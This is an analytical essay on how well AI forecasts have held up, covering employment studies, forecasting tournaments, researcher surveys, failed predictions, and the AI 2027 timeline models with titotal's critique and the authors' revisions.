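*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a larger effect on one group of American workers. It used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the decline was concentrated where people used AI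 to replace work rather than to assist with it.

This is the best early evidence that AI can affect employment within a few years, but other events at the time could also explain it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Those companies may have needed fewer junior programmers even without AI. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption across the whole labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone.

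## How slow and fast forecasts have turned out

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have changed total employment by now, and they have been right. But many of them were badly wrong about what AI would be able to do. Some of the best-known predictions of fast change also missed their dates by years.

### Superforecasters and the mathematics gold medal

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions. Outcomes are now known for 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI then achieved:

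| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so the specialists' figures are not obviously mistakes. The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to excuse. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 (the product of the specialists' four probabilities divided by the product of the superforecasters' four). But the results probably have a common cause, since the same few companies were improving the same kind of model. If they amount to a single surprise,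 they favour the specialists' view by only about 3 to 1.

These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. People who forecast well in the short run did not share any particular view of the long-run risks, so we can't use the tournament to decide whose forecast for 2040 to trust.

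### An expert panel and a survey of enthusiasts

The institute now runs a larger panel, LEAP. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

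In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. That was about one year into a period of some 15.3 years, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The experts were on the right side of 50%, but the date should have surprised them. If the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies that the chance by September 2026 was

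1 − 0.4^(1/15.3) ≈ 6%

Todd was also on the panel and had given 7% by the end of 2027. He finds the same error on other questions. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but AI reached 94% in September.

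People who already expected fast progress did better. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
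| SWE-bench Verified, small programming repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Within this group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. An accurate forecast for next December is therefore weak evidence that the same person's forecast for the 2030s is good. Even short-range accuracy is hard to sustain from one year to the next. Ajeya Cotra, who ranked third of the 421, made new forecasts in mid-January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her forecast for software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

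### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Surveys of AI researchers include more people, but most of the dates they cover are decades away. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could outperform people at every task, compared with 2060 in the survey fourteen months earlier. For the full automation of labour, the 50% date moved from 2164 to 2116.

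The 69-year gap between the survey's forecasts of 2047 and 2116 is odd. The first is for when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is for when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all or nearly all the jobs. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would explain a long delay. But slow adoption should not account for the gap, because respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

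Some of the gap between the forecasts for occupations and for tasks probably comes from how the survey led up to each question. Before asking about all occupations, it asked for dates for particular jobs and had people think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in the abstract. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts also asked half the participants for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that even such small changes can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

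AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to the two questions and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is a fairer summary than either median, because sceptics who quote only 2116 and optimists who quote only 2047 are both relying on how a question was worded.

The same researchers have forecast progress in mathematics poorly. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize one. According to Todd, a survey in December 2024 moved their estimate later, to about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after that survey.

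### Radiologists, robotaxis and 90% of code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would obviously read scans better than they did, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Also in 2016, Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and General Motors planned to start a driverless taxi service in 2019. Both companies missed their dates and later gave up on robotaxis.

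AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had graded five by September 2026. It lists Hinton's as wrong, along with three predictions for 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, was correct, though the superforecasters had thought it very unlikely.

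Only one in five of the Ledger's forecasts succeeded, but the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, and its right-or-wrong verdicts ignore the size of the error. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's claim fits that pattern for some programmers, such as Karpathy, who was leaving about 80% of his code to agents by December 2025, but it was much further off for programmers in general. Hinton's and Ford's forecasts were off by years, which is too long to fit Todd's range.

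Fast forecasts have also been wrong when they concerned only capability. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that AI might manage eight-hour software tasks by that summer. Progress was only a little faster than the historical rate, and Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very large training runs had not produced very large jumps in capability.

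### The *AI 2027* authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, set their scenario in 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later, since AGI could take much longer than expected but could hardly arrive much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the joint statement in Asterisk give these medians for three of the authors:

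| Time of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Thomas Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | |

Several newspapers, including The Guardian, compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Still, the medians had moved two to four years later in seven months, partly because progress had lagged behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

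Then the forecast dates moved back toward the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that their forecasts became slightly earlier again in August. A larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

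The authors' main evidence was METR's estimate for Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Their own model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Either the model or the measurement may be wrong, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The November dates therefore depend heavily on one uncertain estimate.

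Good forecasters can revise often, but if they use evidence well, they should be unable to predict the direction of their next revision. By that standard, Lifland's record up to April 2025 is worse than the later reversals, because the median moved 29 years earlier in five steps and never moved later. Repeatedly underestimating progress produces this pattern. It is unknown whether the current dates are any better, because none of the median dates in the table has arrived.

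### Were the errors opposite?

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as quickly as the fast camp predicts, but more useful only as quickly as the slow camp predicts. If so, slow forecasters would mainly underestimate capability, while fast forecasters would mainly overestimate economic effect.

So far, the record on jobs supports forecasts of gradual adoption. Hinton and Altman expected AI to do people's work sooner than it has, while most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were also much more accurate about technology than about society.

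The suggestion fails for revenue. Epoch AI calls revenue a possible counterexample because even AI Digest's respondents, who were unusually bullish, underestimated it by almost half. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But it also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. *AI 2027* thus overestimated an ability and underestimated how much people would pay for AI, the reverse of what Patel's remark suggests.

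Use at work also grew faster than forecast. Most of the forecasters Todd compares expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This is consistent with national statistics that show little change, because $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of American GDP. A forecaster can greatly underestimate revenue and still be right that the economy as a whole will hardly change.

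### Which forecasts get settled

By 2026, a prediction that something would happen by 2025 can be marked right or wrong, but a prediction that it won't happen until 2050 can only be proven wrong. The dates researchers gave for a Millennium Prize problem did fail, but they are a selected example, and the researchers' other distant dates may yet prove right or even too early. Missed deadlines have the opposite bias, because people remember a famous promise about driverless cars and forget the dull forecasts that came true.

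The choice of questions also matters. Question writers tend to pick tests that models fail today but might pass soon, since a question is not worth asking if nobody expects the answer to change. This favours areas where progress is about to be quick. Few tournaments have asked, for example, when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home.

Survey answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented answers to one question as probabilities of the outcome, when the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later vote. A panellist could be certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" without giving rapid progress itself a 30% chance. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

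The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists put it at 9%. Others cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, so they will test forecasts of economic change as well as of benchmark scores.

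## Whether slow and fast forecasts receive the same scrutiny

Nobody can check most forecasts about the 2030s yet, so readers have to judge them by their reasoning. Critics have given unusually close scrutiny to the reasoning in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027.

### The two models behind *AI 2027*

The first model estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this as a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power. They assume no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption occurs.

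The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements of task length. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success, and they estimated that this length doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to reach about ten working years on METR's scale, which is about 16 doublings away. At a steady 4.5 months each, that takes about six years. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, which would cut that to about three years. The forecast also allows for AI speeding up the research, and its median was 2027.

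The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and adds up the months AI would need to get from mastering them to doing real work at an AI company. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch also used this method and got a median of 2032. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains why they thought AI could master RE-Bench and still might be very far from doing the real job. For example, they thought AI would need about 18 months to learn to work without ready-made feedback, three times Lifland's estimate.

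The second model covers progress after the superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, suppose that this happens in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stops growing. They estimate how long human researchers would need for each further step, then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for human researchers alone | AI's speed-up when the step begins | Median date of completion |
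|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to the level of the best human researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 times | July 2027 |
| To vastly better than any human researcher | 19 years | 25 times | November 2027 |
| To much better than the best people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times | April 2028 |

These steps would take human researchers over a century, but they take 13 months in the model because research speeds up. During the middle step, the speed-up rises from 25 times to 250 times. Nineteen years of work would take nine months at the first speed and less than one month at the second. Most of the inputs are judgements, and the 80% range for the last date is huge, running from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

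### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a long examination of the first model's text and code. titotal says they originally planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading.

The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into

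4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Task length therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

titotal found other problems by comparing the model with the past and the text with the code. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The text described a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that members of the team shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model at all.

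The most widely applicable objection is that METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One predicted that task length would be infinite by 2030, and the other predicted that it would be a few months. Anyone who extends a short trend has this problem, including people who expect the trend to flatten.

The critique had weaknesses too. titotal at first accused the team of a falsehood about the RE-Bench dates, then withdrew the word because one of the team's tables did list the dates. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the critique, but argued in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. titotal also faulted the team at length for thin justification, but was confident, without giving any argument, that AI could not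 set off an intelligence explosion through software alone.

### What the team changed

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues paid titotal $500 and published a full answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted a mistake in the code that made AI's help with research grow too early. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this delayed the median by nine months. This correction, fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own together moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

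The AI 2027 forecasters kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more than 45% probability. METR measures a task by the time people need for it, so an AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite task length. If such an AI is possible, the curve must become vertical at some point. This argument shows that growth must accelerate eventually if superhuman AI arrives, but it does not show that the acceleration has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The forecasters also argue that anyone who lowers the starting task length to nanoseconds should lengthen the first doubling time as well, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That answers the nanosecond test fairly well.

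The team's own rebuilding of the model changed the forecast much more. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's middle estimate for every input. Two of those five years came from predicting that AI would contribute less to research before full automation, partly because the old model had assumed, without the team noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. In 2026 Lifland and colleagues also stopped relying on task length alone and added measures such as how much AI speeds up coding.

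Their dates have since moved back towards 2027. titotal was right about several faults in the model, but finding them could not show when AI would arrive. A forecast of fast or slow progress can be badly argued and still turn out to be correct.

### Thorstad on intelligence explosions

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea behind the second model, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For this to happen, growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time. Thorstad thinks a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step can also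 hold up all the others, physical resources run short, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Thorstad argues that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the hypothesis's best-known philosophical defenders, do too little to overcome these doubts.

In his point about ideas, he anticipated the error that the AI Futures Project later found in its own work. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the last. In the new one, the typical doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better research judgement alone drives progress. But the doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations, so diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion.

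The scenario Thorstad disputes is also much more extreme than transformative AI. Machines could do most of the economy's work without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than any human. Even if his whole argument is correct, it doesn't show that AI will change the economy slowly.

### How closely have critics checked slow forecasts?

*AI as Normal Technology* has received plenty of attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, have publicly debated the *AI 2027* team. But the essay gives no probabilities, so critics had little to recalculate. Narayanan and Kapoor also did not try to answer objections point by point, which they said would have made the essay several times longer. The AI Futures Project reports that it could not get them to commit to a date, so it had to guess from their comparison with the 50-to-100-year gap between industrialisation and electrification.

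Steve Newman came closest to giving slow and fast forecasts the same scrutiny. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman lists what the *AI 2027* scenario requires: AI must greatly accelerate its own development, become good at nearly everything, learn this in the laboratory without much experience of the world, and get started without much help from AI. The scenario also requires that almost nothing unexpected go wrong. By its end, research runs 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. Newman shows how four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own, could multiply to that figure: ten times better choices of experiment, five times as much learned from each, none lost to bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and 25 times less computing power for each (10 × 5 × 2 × 25).

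In a companion piece, *Lab vs. Life*, Newman reduces *AI as Normal Technology* to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep control of AI even when they are tempted to give it up. People from both camps commented on early versions of his work.

Sarma and colleagues are less even-handed when they recommend stress tests. They want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions behind models based on computing power and forecasts of very rapid AI progress, as climate scientists and economists do with their own models. They argue that these models increasingly shape expectations and investment, which is a good reason to test them but also applies to slow estimates. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add very little to productivity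 growth, and because that estimate helps shape budget forecasts, it deserves at least as much checking as a scenario published online.

Economists have checked Acemoglu's estimate thoroughly. Aghion and Bunel replaced three of his inputs, and Arnon found that he had apparently misread the index behind one of them. The apparent mistake went uncorrected when the estimate was published in an academic journal, much as reviewers had missed the error in the *AI 2027* code. The *AI 2027* team added corrections to its original page and published new dates, whereas in June 2026 Acemoglu was still giving much the same figure for the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate. He may have other grounds for the figure, but anyone who quotes it should know that its original derivation is in doubt.

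The 2023 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also faced tough questions from people besides Christiano. In the response to titotal, Kokotajlo recalls objecting that a forecast by Sanders put the computation needed to run transformative AI 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. The same response mentions a model by Tom Davidson that put transformative AI at around 2040 until corrections to some key inputs brought the date forward to about 2030. Scrutiny can therefore move a forecast date earlier as well as later, so an unchecked slow forecast is not a safe default.

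Slow forecasts with numbers have been scrutinized about as closely as *AI 2027*. Most of the slow forecasts that haven't been give no timeline more specific than "decades".

### The same four questions for both

The opening questions apply to both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. With a fast forecast, the question about ways round an obstacle becomes how progress could still be slow.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
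|---|---|---|
| What does it hold fixed? | A trend in task length that continues or accelerates, with no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or supply disruption | AI's need for a lot of feedback from real use, and institutions' caution |
| What does it treat as necessary? | Automated coding, then research judgement at least as good as the best human's | Use at work, then changes to firms, laws and habits |
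| Which ways round does it rule out? | Skills learned from coding fail to carry over, or AI needs years of experience outside the laboratory | AI learns from few examples, helps to install itself, or transforms AI companies and armies first |
| For how long must this remain true? | About three years | Decades |

*AI 2027* depends on more things going right than *AI as Normal Technology*, whose assumptions have to hold for longer. Suppose each of Newman's five requirements for the fast scenario has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are met is then 33%. Now suppose the slow forecast depends on a single assumption, that AI needs a lot of feedback from real use, and that each year there is a 4% chance that someone removes that need. The assumption then has an 88% chance of holding for three years and a 44% chance of holding for twenty. The percentages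 are invented, but they show why a long list of premises looks more fragile than a short one, even when the short one has to hold for much longer.

The published claims are also milder than the versions people repeat. Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, and Narayanan and Kapoor also described a median outcome.

### Who has to prove what?

Sceptics can defend unequal scrutiny by saying that forecasts that break with the past need more evidence, which is a sound starting point. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, cars and computers spread, so a forecast of 30% a year needs a very good argument.

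It is hard to decide which past evidence a forecast should rely on. The AI Futures Project cites a Tyler Cowen article from 3 March 2020 that described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that the world seldom changes very quickly and that very bad outcomes are rare. Both groups relied on the past, and the growthers were right. One case cannot show which approach is usually right, and the project mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible example in favor of the base-raters.

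Fast trends often mislead as well. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. The AI Futures Project calculates that if this trend continued, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It admits that the calculation is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It suggests expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, METR's trend, which began in 2019, might continue until about 2033, while 2% economic growth could continue for another century and a half.

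These two trends have coexisted for seven years because AI has been too small a part of the economy to change its growth much. They conflict only if AI becomes capable and widely used enough to do a large share of the economy's work. A sceptic who cites 150 years of steady growth assumes this won't happen by the date in question, while an optimist who extends METR's curve to the whole economy assumes it will, and each needs to justify that assumption.

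Another reason for the imbalance is that detail attracts criticism. The *AI 2027* team published its code, so anybody could change it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero even before reading titotal's critique. *AI 2027* offers bets to people who disagree and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), the host was still questioning Lifland about its premises, from the growth of task length to the number of AI companies. A vague forecast such as "decades" has no code to check, which makes it harder to attack but no more likely to be true.

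Detail can also lead readers to trust a forecast more than they should. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* went viral because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and most of them can't have read the code. Critics had good reason to start with a forecast that so many people took seriously.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If transformative AI arrives in 2029 and governments have planned for 2050, they may have no time to respond, whereas preparing too early mostly wastes money. Some people conclude that slow forecasts should get more scrutiny. Others worry about the harm from false alarms, such as rules that hold back useful medicines, and want more evidence for fast forecasts. Both arguments are about what to do, and neither changes the probability that AI will arrive by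 a given year. In the response to titotal, Lifland gives the example of a student who sees a 10% chance that AGI will arrive during law school and enrols anyway. A defence ministry could accept the same 10% and begin preparing at once.
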